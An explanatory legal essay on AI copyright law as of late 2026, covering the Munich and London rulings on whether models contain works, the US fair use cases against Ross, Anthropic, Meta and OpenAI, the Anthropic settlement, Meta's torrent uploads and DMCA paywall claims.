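If a model counts as a copy of a book, every download distributes another copy. Cooper and colleagues point out in their study of downloadable models that users downloaded Llama 3.1 70B about 105,000 times in May 2025, and that American courts can order the destruction of infringing copies. At the time of their study, American judges had not accepted the argument that a model is a copy. Courts in Munich and London ruled on the question in November 2025.

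In the Munich case, GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and composers, sued two OpenAI companies over nine song lyrics. GEMA said ChatGPT reproduced them largely word for word in reply to simple questions, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). On November 11 the court ruled mostly in GEMA's favor. It found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in reproducible form, and held that this memorization is itself a reproduction under copyright law, as Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* explains. The court relied partly on the very high probabilities the models gave the lyrics' tokens, "often close to 100%" according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. It also refused to apply the EU's exception for data mining, reasoning that a text that stays in the model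 no longer serves any analysis.

The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) reports that the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its model and in its answers, to disclose its revenue from them and to pay damages. A filter could keep the lyrics out of the answers, but it apparently would not satisfy the order to stop reproducing them in the model. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and Hogan Lovells lists the case as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court.

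The same regional court extended its reasoning to music on July 31, 2026, ruling for GEMA against Suno, an American company whose model generates songs. The court compared the model to a JPEG image or an MP3 file, which discards some detail but still counts as a copy, according to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026).

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. That left the narrower question of whether Stability had imported an "infringing copy" by bringing the finished model into the country. On November 4, Justice Joanna Smith accepted that a model can be an "article" under the relevant law, but held that a model which "does not store or reproduce any copyright works"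 is not an infringing copy, as Engadget's *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case* reports.

In December 2025 the judge in the UK High Court case *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* gave Getty permission to appeal, writing in her order that the issue is a pure question of law on which reasonable lawyers may differ. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* lists the appeal as pending.

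The measurements support the Munich court's view that a model can contain a work. A model that can generate all of *Harry Potter* nearly word for word can fairly be compared to a compressed file. The comparison fails for *Sandman Slim* and for most books in most models, so a ruling about nine lyrics doesn't establish whether GPT-4o contains any other lyric.

The token probabilities are weaker evidence of memorization than they seem. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 per token both count as "close to 100%", but a model would reproduce a 200-token lyric in full about 13 percent of the time at 0.99 and 82 percent at 0.999. Songs also repeat their choruses, and a model can copy a chorus from earlier in the text even if the song is new to it. Running the same calculation on songs written after the models' training cutoffs would have made the evidence stronger. Still, if the models produced the lyrics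 at length in reply to simple questions, chance is not a plausible explanation.

The London ruling rests on a finding about one image model, which measurements of text models can neither confirm nor refute. The judge found limited trademark infringement because earlier versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes generated pictures with Getty's watermark on them. The watermarks hint at memorization, since a model is likely to memorize a mark that appears on a great many training photographs, but they aren't evidence that the model stored any of the photographs. "Does not store" would be wrong as a description of AI models in general. Google told the U.S. Copyright Office in 2023 that no copy of the training data is present in a model, which is hard to reconcile with the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

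The two courts disagree less than their results suggest, because both asked whether the work was in the model. Under the London court's test, Llama 3.1 70B could well be an infringing copy of *Harry Potter*. In its appeal, Getty argues that a model can be an infringing copy without containing the work, as long as making the model in Britain would have infringed copyright, according to Tobitt (2025) in the trade publication Press Gazette. If Getty wins on that point, an English court deciding such a claim would no longer need to measure memorization.

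Under the Munich approach, measurement would matter more, and the court would have to choose what to measure. It described lyrics as "reproducibly" contained in the model. That wording seems to fit the 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* that someone could realistically extract from Llama 3.1 70B better than the 68.5 percent that the model has memorized.

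## Fair use and AI training in the United States

A developer copies a book several times before a model exists, so an American court can find infringement even if the finished model stores none of it. The developer's main defense is fair use. *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026), a chart on law professor Edward Lee's blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, lists 138 US suits as of August 29, 2026. The chart includes suits that the parties have settled or dropped and suits against shadow libraries such as Anna's Archive, so fewer than 138 are live disputes over training. The leading rulings so far come from three cases, and a fourth, against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York, is still undecided.

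### The four factors

Under section 107 of the Copyright Act, judges decide fair use case by case, weighing together the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copyrighted work, the amount copied, and the effect on the work's potential market or value. *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026), by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, describes the main question as whether the use serves a different purpose from the original or takes over its market by reproducing its protected expression.

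Judges call a use transformative if it adds something new, with a different purpose or character. The Washington Examiner published its article on Wegovy to inform readers. A developer that copies the article for training uses it to adjust a model's weights, which looks like a different purpose. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed in the New York case, describes training as a way to learn "statistical patterns in written text". But the developer is arguably also building a product that, like the article, tells people about Wegovy. Much of the dispute over purpose depends on which description a judge accepts. The Copyright Office's May 2025 report takes a middle position. As Cleary Gottlieb summarizes it, training can often be transformative, particularly for research, but is less so when the developer wants a model that produces similar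 works or competes in the same market. A commercial purpose counts against the developer, but matters less the more transformative the use is.

The nature of the work usually matters less. Novels get more protection than news reports because copyright doesn't cover facts. Unpublished works also get more protection than published ones.

Training normally copies the whole work, which would ordinarily count against the developer. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), however, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, approved Google's scanning of whole books for a search service that showed only short snippets. The judges cared mainly about how much text the public could read as a substitute for the book. Memorization therefore matters to fair use as well as to whether a model is itself a copy. Lee (2025) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that even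 the training of a model that routinely reproduces works might not be fair use, because its developer had not built adequate safeguards.

The effect on the market is the most disputed factor, and rights holders claim three kinds of harm. The first is direct substitution, in which people use the new product instead of the original work. The second is the loss of license fees that the developer would otherwise have paid. The third is market dilution, in which a model's output harms authors by flooding their market with competing books or articles, even if none of them copies an existing one.

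### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short statements of the points of law in a judicial opinion. Ross Intelligence, a startup, built a search engine for about ten million opinions, which are not under copyright. It answered lawyers' questions with passages from the opinions and did not generate text.

To train the engine, Ross hired a company called LegalEase to write about 25,000 memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, which the writers labeled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers based many questions on Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" passage was usually the one Westlaw linked to the headnote. In effect, the engine learned matches that Westlaw's editors had already made, although its users never saw a headnote.

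The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, examined 2,830 headnotes that Ross's expert had found close to the memo questions. He concluded that for 2,243 of them the question was so similar to the headnote, and so different from the opinion, that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. In February 2025 he ruled that the use was not fair, after first planning to leave the market question to a jury. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, Bibas found that the amount copied favored Ross because no headnotes appeared in its results. But he gave the most weight to the effect on the market, and he counted harm to Westlaw's potential sales of training data as well as to Westlaw itself.

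The copyright scholar Matthew Sag (2025) objected in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* that the Supreme Court no longer ranks the factors this way. He still thought the finding of market harm might be reasonable on these facts, since Ross openly meant to compete with Westlaw.

The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, upheld the decision on September 29, 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls it the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, described the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She held that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright and that Ross had used them for a "highly similar purpose" to become a direct competitor.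 Ross had run advertisements comparing its service with Westlaw, its executives hoped to replace Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

On appeal, Thomson Reuters also claimed lost license fees. It argued that a market for training data existed because Ross had paid another company for the material after failing to get a license, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Ross replied that nobody else used headnotes to train AI. Thomson Reuters had trained its own search tool on them, but that involved no license sale. In her opening summary of the court's reasons, Montgomery-Reeves mentioned competition and similar purpose, not license fees. The ruling therefore applies most clearly to companies that train a product on a rival's work to replace that rival.

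The two sides in the larger dispute read the decision differently. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, argues in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the decision threatens chatbot developers too. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the judges' treatment of both fair use and merger. Under the merger doctrine, copyright doesn't protect a sentence if there are only a few ways to express its idea, which may be true of many statements of law.

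The rights holders have a good point. Ross lost even though its users never saw the copied text, which is hard to reconcile with the Department of Justice's argument that training can't replace a work because it reveals nothing to the public. But Ross copied from the one company it wanted to replace, and used the material for the same purpose, matching legal questions to passages. A chatbot that is trained on trillions of tokens and also writes code and emails is a different kind of product. The Third Circuit's decision also doesn't bind courts in New York or California, where most of the chatbot cases are.

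### Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta

In June 2025, two federal judges in Northern California ruled two days apart on whether training AI on books was fair use. Both called the training highly transformative and ruled for the AI company in each case on that question, but they disagreed about market harm.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that using books to train Claude was fair use and "spectacularly" transformative. The authors had not shown that Claude gave the public copies or close imitations of their books. They argued that training would lead to an "explosion" of competing works. Alsup replied that the same complaint could be made about teaching schoolchildren to write, and that copyright does not protect authors from this kind of competition.

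Alsup also held that Anthropic's scanning of printed books was fair use. The company had bought millions of books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and thrown the paper away. He reasoned that each scan replaced a copy Anthropic had paid for, took up less space and was searchable, and that Anthropic didn't distribute the scans. This holding is narrower than the one on training because it depends on the digital file replacing the paper book. Alsup did not extend it to a permanent library of pirated books, and Anthropic later settled that claim.

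In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vincent Chhabria also ruled for the company, but he thought similar training would often be unlawful. Richard Kadrey and other writers had sued over the use of their books to train Llama. Chhabria found the use highly transformative, because people read books for entertainment or education, whereas Llama can edit an email, translate a passage or write a skit. The remaining question was whether the use harmed the market for the books.

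The writers argued that Llama could reproduce their books and that Meta had deprived them of license fees. Chhabria called both arguments "clear losers". The writers had no evidence that Llama's output contained their protected expression or had reduced their sales. Consistent with this, later measurements found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost nothing of Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*. A writer whose books a model had memorized might have done better. Chhabria also described the market for training licenses as theoretical and held that authors have no right to control the market for a transformative use.

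He thought the writers could have had a much stronger case on market dilution. In his view, no earlier technology had come close to language models' potential to "flood the market with competing works", and companies building such models "will generally need to pay copyright holders". He rejected Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren because one person can use a language model to produce countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the usual time. But the writers had barely raised market dilution and offered no meaningful evidence of it, so Meta won. Ohio State University Libraries point out that such evidence might have taken the case to a jury or even won it for the writers outright.

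The decision did not settle a separate claim about Meta's use of torrents to download books, or the rights of authors who hadn't sued. Chhabria's comments on dilution are dicta, meaning they weren't necessary to decide the case, so other courts may follow them but don't have to.

### Is competition from new works a copyright harm?

The table sets out how judges and government agencies have treated the two most disputed kinds of market harm.

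| | Lost fees for training licenses | Market dilution |
|---|---|---|
| Bibas, trial judge in *Ross* (2025) | Counts | Not at issue |
| Alsup in *Bartz* (2025) | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Chhabria in *Kadrey* (2025) | Doesn't count | Counts, if authors prove it |
| Copyright Office (2025) | Can count | Can count |
| Justice Department (2026) | Opposes a broad license requirement | Doesn't count |

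Suppose readers buy a million romance novels a year, all by human authors. People then use a language model to write acceptable romances that take 30 percent of those sales without copying a plot, character or sentence from any existing book. The human authors lose 300,000 sales, and judges disagree about whether copyright law takes account of that harm.

The Department of Justice gives two reasons to reject Judge Chhabria's view that AI training can be unfair because the model's output competes with the original books. One is that training and output are separate uses, so harm from the output can't make the training unfair. The other is that a book that copies no protected expression isn't the kind of substitute that counts against fair use, because copyright doesn't protect genres. The department cites Joan Didion, who typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked.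 It argues that, on Chhabria's reasoning, Didion would have owed Hemingway something every time she published.

The argument for treating training and output separately has a weakness, because the government counts benefits of the output, such as help with writing stories, songs and film scripts, in favor of training. If training and output are separate, those benefits should be irrelevant to training as well. If they are connected, a judge should consider the harms along with the benefits. Chhabria's objection to Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren also applies to the Didion comparison, since one writer working for decades can't flood a market.

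The argument that copyright doesn't protect anyone from competition as such is stronger. It has some support in the Second Circuit, whose precedents will bind the judge in the New York case. In *Authors Guild v. Google*, the court considered whether the public received enough of the original text to replace the book. Judge Pierre Leval, who wrote that opinion, took a similar approach in *Romanova v. Amilus* in 2025, according to Cleary Gottlieb. Supporters of the dilution theory can answer that neither case involved a product that could generate an unlimited number of competing works. They can also cite the statute, which refers to the effect on a work's "potential market" or "value" and doesn't mention similarity.

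The Copyright Office accepted the dilution theory in its report while calling this "uncharted territory". The Department of Justice called the office's reasoning "threadbare" and urged the court to give it no deference, citing a 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended judges' deference to federal agencies on the meaning of statutes. The department also noted that the Register of Copyrights, who heads the office, is challenging her removal. The federal government has therefore taken both sides of this question within sixteen months, and neither opinion binds a judge.

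Even a court that accepted the dilution theory would have to decide how much of the harm the copying had caused. A model trained without one particular romance novel would write romances just as well, so a judge who looked at each book separately would nearly always find no effect. The Supreme Court has told judges to consider what would happen if conduct like the defendant's became widespread, which would let authors ask about all their books together. Sales figures alone wouldn't show the effect of copying them, so authors would need to compare the model with one trained only on licensed and public-domain text, which might also write passable romances.

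Claims for lost license fees can be circular. Anyone who copies a work could have paid for permission, so if the missing payment always counted as harm, almost no unlicensed copying would be fair. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), a case about a company that photocopied journal articles for its scientists, the Second Circuit held that judges should count lost fees only in markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. So in New York, unlike in *Kadrey*, much may depend on whether a market for training licenses exists.

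In a joint brief quoted in Albanese (2026), *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Association of American Publishers and others argue against fair use where licensing is "practical, beneficial, and commercially reasonable". Sag (2026), in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, replies that developers can license a few valuable, concentrated sources such as Reddit but not the trillions of tokens that a leading model needs. Both could be right, because OpenAI could negotiate with the largest newspaper and book publishers but not with the owner of every website in a crawl. A judge could treat those two groups differently, although a small website would then have less protection than a large publisher against the same kind of copying.

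The Department of Justice adds that requiring payment would leave AI development to the largest technology companies and mostly benefit old media companies with large archives. That is a reasonable policy concern, but it does little to show whether a particular publisher has lost a sale. The government took no position on whether licensing on this scale would be feasible.

### In re OpenAI

*In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* may settle some of these questions, at least for now. The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that a dozen similar cases went to a single judge in Manhattan, Sidney Stein, in April 2025. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the news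 publishers alone say the companies copied 10.8 million of their works.

The government filed its statement on September 1, 2026, and later that month both sides asked Stein to rule without a trial. A 19-page filing from the Department of Justice is unusual in a private copyright case, and Fischer and Flynn (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article, that it surprised key agencies. Sag, who agrees with most of the statement, notes that the government doesn't need the court's permission to file one and that the judge is free to ignore it. Sterne Kessler's *The DOJ Chimes In on Fair Use and AI* points out that the statement doesn't address whether a developer may train on pirated copies, which the plaintiffs say OpenAI did.

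#### The evidence on displaced books

In October, Stein removed from the evidence a study suggesting that AI-written books were displacing books by people. OpenAI had argued that the study's author failed to disclose a conflict of interest over funding. The author denies the conflict, but the plaintiffs did not oppose the request, according to Albanese. The order concerned disclosure, so it doesn't show that the study's findings were wrong. Losing the study still hurts the plaintiffs, since Meta won *Kadrey* because the plaintiffs in that case lacked this kind of evidence.

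#### The publishers' arguments

PayAuthors, a website that tracks AI copyright cases, summarizes the news publishers' October 23 brief in *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). The publishers argue that newspapers and ChatGPT serve the same purpose, delivering news to readers, and that OpenAI and Microsoft copied their articles whole. They also say the companies have to prove that the copying did not harm the market, so weak evidence of harm should not by itself defeat the publishers.

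The publishers also rely on the Supreme Court's 2023 decision about Andy Warhol's portraits of the musician Prince, in which the court looked for a justification when a copy served much the same purpose as the original. They say that OpenAI and Microsoft have none, because the companies' own experts admit that the models didn't need news articles to learn general language skills. This argument is strong on justification but could weaken the publishers' claim of market harm. If a model would be almost as good without their articles, copying them did little to create a competitor. The publishers would have to show that news articles gave ChatGPT something more specific, such as knowledge of events that only reporters had covered.

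The publishers separately claim that OpenAI's text extraction programs were designed to strip out copyright notices. Ordinary extraction often removes such notices too, so their absence from the training data doesn't show that OpenAI meant to remove them. The design of OpenAI's programs would be better evidence of its intent.

#### OpenAI's arguments

OpenAI answered the publishers' motion on the same day. Its lawyers argue that *Bartz* and *Kadrey* support its training and that the facts of *Ross* were different, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). An expert for OpenAI searched a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations for word-for-word reproduction and found 24 instances, or about one in 830,000. OpenAI says the publishers' experts found similarly low rates.

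At that rate, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 instances. This is good evidence that ChatGPT seldom gives users article text. That evidence matters most for judging the amount copied and direct substitution. The rate doesn't measure how much text the model stores, because few users try to extract articles. A count of exact copies could also miss close paraphrases, some of which may infringe.

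The figure also doesn't refute the complaint that people read ChatGPT's answers instead of the news. A chatbot can give someone curious about the Wegovy decision all they want to know, such as the new dose and the date, which are facts anyone may repeat. That loss of readers could be the most serious harm to a newspaper, but copyright may not cover it. Publishers would then need either the dilution theory or a claim for lost license fees.

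OpenAI further disputes whether the publishers own and have registered millions of the articles, and whether damages should apply to each article separately. In ordinary cases, a copyright owner who qualifies for statutory damages gets at least $750 per work. If all 10.8 million works qualified separately, the minimum would be

$$10{,}800{,}000 \times \$750 = \$8.1 \text{ billion}.$$

A court that counted whole issues or databases as single works would reach a far lower figure. The publishers want damages per article.

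#### The outside briefs and the timetable

Stein approved 56 briefs from outsiders, known as amicus briefs, on November 6. Of the 52 filed by the October 30 deadline, 26 supported the plaintiffs, 18 supported OpenAI and Microsoft, and eight were neutral, according to Albanese. Writers' groups took both sides. PEN America and the Hollywood writers' unions backed the plaintiffs, while the Authors Alliance, along with the American Library Association, backed the companies. Pamela Samuelson and Sag, two prominent copyright scholars, supported neither side, although OpenAI included an excerpt from Sag's brief in a collection of statements favoring fair use.

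Both sides have finished their written arguments. On November 24, the Authors Guild reported in *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) that Stein would next schedule a hearing and then decide on a factual record that both sides have agreed on. He had not ruled by early December. The losing side will probably appeal to the Second Circuit, which could rule differently from the Third Circuit in *Ross* because the products are so different.

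### Articles fetched for an answer

A ruling that training is fair use would not necessarily protect a chatbot that fetches an article and repeats it to a user. OpenAI itself accuses the publishers of confusing pretraining with web browsing, the separate feature that lets ChatGPT discuss current news. The publishers' motion covers only training, but their response to the companies' motions also argues that retrieval is not fair use, according to PayAuthors.

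The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, argued in a brief supporting neither side that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. Rijo reports that on October 30, OpenAI published excerpts from 20 filings that it said supported fair use, and that the foundation's brief was not among them.

The fair use answer could differ between training and retrieval, as the Washington Examiner article illustrates. In training, the article is a tiny part of the text that shapes the weights. In retrieval, ChatGPT might read it to tell a user what happened with the FDA's decision, which is much closer to the newspaper's own purpose. If ChatGPT's reply follows the reporter's sentences, the user also has less reason to visit the site.

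OpenAI has a reasonable defense if the answer gives only the dose and a link, because the user receives facts and no protected wording. Search engines also copy whole pages to work, and the Second Circuit accepted that in Google's case because users saw only snippets. Retrieval may therefore be fair when the answer is short and unfair when it closely follows the article. A judge would need to look at what ChatGPT usually produces, because the feature can produce both kinds of answer.

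The claim for lost license fees is also less circular here because publishers already sell developers access to current and paywalled articles, as the Department of Justice acknowledges. A court therefore need not speculate about a future market. The department limited its support to training and conceded that an output that reconstructs and distributes an original work may not be transformative.

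Retrieval is also central to cases outside Stein's court. ChatGPT Is Eating the World lists suits by Dow Jones, the New York Times, the Chicago Tribune, CNN and Encyclopaedia Britannica against the AI search company Perplexity. Even a complete victory for OpenAI on training would not decide those suits.

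## Pirated books and bypassed paywalls

A court can hold that training a model on a book is fair use and still find the developer liable for how it got the book. Fair use excuses a particular use of a work, so a judge can assess the download, the stored file and the training copy separately. A ruling that training is fair use also doesn't settle claims over acts other than copying. Sharing a book with strangers infringes the separate right of distribution, and American law forbids breaking a technical lock that controls access to a work.

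### The collections and who used them

Most of the pirated text in these cases came from a few shadow libraries. Library Genesis (LibGen) offers millions of books and scientific papers. The Pirate Library Mirror and Anna's Archive copy other shadow libraries, and Sci-Hub specializes in papers. Books3, which Meta used to train Llama, is a smaller collection assembled as training data from the books on Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site, according to Van der Sar's TorrentFreak article *Ex-Meta Researcher Torrented Pirated Books Dataset*.

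Dataset makers included Books3 in larger corpora such as the Pile and RedPajama, so a developer could train on pirated books without visiting a shadow library. Authors have sued Apple, Salesforce and Adobe over models they say were trained on such corpora, according to the Copyright Alliance's *AI Copyright Lawsuit Developments in 2025*.

The *Order on Fair Use* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Judge Alsup's ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, gives the fullest account of one developer's conduct. Ben Mann, a cofounder of Anthropic, downloaded Books3 in early 2021 and at least five million copies of books from LibGen that June. Anthropic took at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror in July 2022. Alsup found that Mann and the company knew these copies were pirated. He wrote that Anthropic could have bought books but wanted to avoid what its chief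 executive, Dario Amodei, called a "legal/practice/business slog". Anthropic later grew wary of training on pirated books, but kept them. In 2024 it hired a former Google manager, who asked major publishers about licenses, let the conversations lapse, and then bought printed books. Alsup held that scanning those printed books was fair use.

Meta told a New York court in August 2026 that it had obtained data from Books3, LibGen, Anna's Archive, Z-Library and Sci-Hub to research and train its Llama models, according to PayAuthors' *Meta's answer in Hobbs v. Meta admits downloading LibGen* (2026). Meta had tried to license books from publishers but gave up when this proved harder than it expected, according to *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of an earlier case.

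### The ruling on Anthropic's library

Anthropic argued that its downloads were lawful because it needed the books for training, which Alsup held to be fair use. He rejected the argument because the company had also put the books in a general research library, planned to "store everything forever", and kept copies it had decided not to use for training. At the hearing, Anthropic accepted that fair use would not excuse someone who kept pirated copies for other purposes. The company had resisted disclosing which copies it had trained on, and Alsup counted the missing information against it because a defendant has to prove fair use.

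Alsup found that all four fair-use factors weighed against the pirated library, as the law firm Baker Botts explains in *Out of the Shadow Library*. He also called piracy of books that are available for sale "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the copier uses them at once and then discards them. But he didn't need that broader rule to decide the case, because Anthropic had kept its copies. A developer that downloaded a pirated book, trained on it and deleted it would therefore have some room to argue fair use, though Alsup would probably reject the argument.

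Judge Chhabria took a different view two days later in *Kadrey v. Meta*. He considered the use of shadow libraries relevant, but treated Meta's downloading as a step toward training, so the transformative purpose of training counted in favor of the download too. On his approach, the two are a single use because nobody can train on a book without first getting a copy. Alsup treated them as separate uses, so a right to train on a book doesn't excuse pirating it. Alsup's approach protects book sales by requiring developers to pay for their copies like other readers. But it can also make the legality of identical training runs depend on a purchase that adds only a few dollars per title to the publisher's sales, or nothing if the developer buys the book used, as Anthropic often did.

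No appeals court has chosen between them. The *Ross* appeal didn't involve shadow libraries, and Anthropic settled before the Ninth Circuit could review Alsup's ruling. In June 2026 the *Kadrey* plaintiffs asked Chhabria to let them appeal the downloading question to the Ninth Circuit early, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey asks Judge Chhabria to certify for interlocutory appeal to 9th Circuit* (2026). By the end of July it was clear there would be no early appeal, according to Contreras's *AI Copyright Litigation Update* (2026).

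### The settlement

Alsup ordered a trial over the pirated library and certified a class, which allowed three authors to sue on behalf of the copyright owners of hundreds of thousands of books. The parties agreed to settle in August 2025. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case, gave the settlement final approval on July 20, 2026 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026).

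Anthropic will pay $1.5 billion for 482,460 works, or about $3,100 each before costs. It downloaded seven million copies, but many were duplicates, and the class covers only books from LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror that have a standard book number and whose owners registered the copyright in time. Owners had claimed 91.3 percent of the covered works by April 2026.

The judge cut the lawyers' fees from the $187.5 million they requested to about $101.6 million. The writer Courtney Milan calculates that this leaves about $3,127 for each claimed work, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). If a publishing contract is still in force, the author and publisher normally split the payment equally. The British publisher Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list, so its half would be about $21 million. Anthropic is paying in four installments that run to 2027. By early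 September, law firms outside the class counsel had filed two appeals over fees and one class member had filed a broader appeal, which could delay payments.

In return, class members give up claims about Anthropic's past copying of the listed books. They keep any claims about what Claude writes and about Anthropic's conduct from August 25, 2025 onward. Anthropic must destroy the pirated copies, but not its models. Some authors had asked for the models to be deleted, but the judge ruled that this went beyond the settlement.

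The full headline of the Associated Press' *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026) describes the books as "used to train Claude". Anthropic disputes this, stating in the settlement that the LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror data was not in the training corpus of any model it released commercially. Alsup had found that Anthropic used parts of both collections to train various models. Both can be true if Anthropic never released those models commercially. Anthropic's statement doesn't mention Books3.

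### Why a company that had won on training would settle

A copyright owner who registered in time can ask for statutory damages, which a court sets within a legal range without proof of actual loss. The range is normally $750 to $30,000 per work. The minimum can fall to $200 if the infringer had no reason to know that the copying was unlawful, and the maximum can rise to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. The award is for each work, not each copy, so the five copies of Andrea Bartz's novel *The Herd* in Anthropic's library would count once.

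| Average award per work | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|
| $200 | $96 million |
| $750 | $362 million |
| $3,109 (the settlement) | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 | $72.4 billion |

Anthropic's annual revenue was a little over one billion dollars in the figures before Alsup, so an award near the top of the range could have ended the company. Even a mostly lenient jury could have cost it more than the settlement. If jurors had awarded the minimum for nearly every book and the maximum for a share $w$ of them, the total would have reached $1.5 billion when

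$$750(1-w) + 150{,}000\,w = 3{,}109,$$

which gives $w \approx 0.016$, or about 7,600 books. Alsup's finding that the company knew the books were pirated would have helped the authors argue that the infringement was willful.

The size of the class mattered as much as the ruling because the three authors who sued had only six books in the pirated collections. Without a class, they could have won at most $900,000 in statutory damages. Anthropic's request that the Ninth Circuit overturn the class certification was still pending when the parties settled.

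The authors also had reasons to accept about 2 percent of the theoretical maximum. If Anthropic had won its challenge to the class, most of them would have had to sue individually or drop their claims. The judge noted that a multibillion-dollar award might also not have survived review, because several courts have questioned whether due process allows such totals for a large class. Owners of 1,802 works still opted out on time, and about 100 authors and publishers who left the settlement have since filed their own suits.

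### Meta's uploads

The remaining part of the *Kadrey* authors' case concerns BitTorrent, a method of sharing large files in pieces. Each computer downloading a file normally sends the pieces it already has to others. Meta admits that "some data was uploaded" while it was downloading books this way. Giving pieces of a book to strangers may infringe the distribution right even if copying the book for training was fair use. Statutory damages are the same per work whichever right the defendant infringed, so a win on this claim could bring authors as much money as a win on training.

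Meta replies that the uploads were "part-and-parcel" of a fair use. According to Van der Sar's *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*, Meta argues that BitTorrent was more efficient and reliable than other methods, and was the only way to get the books in bulk from Anna's Archive. It also argues that uploading is simply how the protocol works.

The publishers suing Meta in related cases say uploading was a setting Meta could have changed. A Meta engineer had written a script to stop uploads after a download finished, though apparently not during it. The publishers asked the court to make OpenAI and Anthropic disclose how they had set up their own BitTorrent software. Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson refused, because an expert can test what such programs allow without the two companies' records.

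Meta's own witness weakened its argument for torrenting LibGen. According to PayAuthors' *Meta's torrenting witness, now public* (2026), he testified that one engineer had downloaded about seven million LibGen files directly in 2023, without BitTorrent, so Meta did not need to torrent at least those files. The testimony doesn't affect Meta's claim about Anna's Archive. The witness also said that the engineers who ran the torrent scripts did not understand the upload settings, and that any distribution was unintentional. That might lower the damages, but copyright infringement doesn't require intent.

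The authors still have to show what Meta uploaded. Meta doesn't know how much it uploaded, and its expert plans to estimate the amount from cloud computing bills and server logs. On October 19, 2026, Hixson ordered the company to identify everyone who decided to download or torrent from LibGen and Anna's Archive, and to explain how it acquired nine terabytes of shadow-library data that it later deleted, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026).

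Entrepreneur Media's case is due to be the first in this group to go to trial, in spring 2027. Music publishers made a similar distribution claim against Anthropic in January 2026. No appeals court has yet decided whether fair use can cover uploads made while collecting training data.

### Paywalls and other locks

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 American law, prohibits bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Doing so is a violation in itself, with statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act. In December 2025 a group of video creators sued ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, under this section alone, alleging that it evaded YouTube's protections to collect millions of videos for a video-generating model. At the minimum rate, damages for a million acts would be $200 million. Independent musicians have made similar claims against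 the song generators Suno and Udio.

Whether fair use is a defense to such a claim is disputed. The section states that it doesn't affect defenses to copyright infringement, "including fair use". A developer can read this as protecting anyone who breaks a digital lock for a lawful purpose. Copyright owners can answer that it preserves fair use only against infringement claims, and that breaking a lock is a separate offense. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that owners can sue over a broken lock without showing infringement, but it left the fair use question open. No appeals court has decided that question for AI training. If the owners' reading prevails, a court could find that training is fair use and still award damages for every locked page the developer accessed.

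A court also has to decide which barriers count as access controls. A password requirement is a strong case, while a robots.txt file is a weak one because crawlers follow it only by custom. Many newspaper paywalls fall in between. Some sites send the whole article to every visitor but hide it with a script, so a crawler that doesn't run the script gets the full text without having to disable anything.

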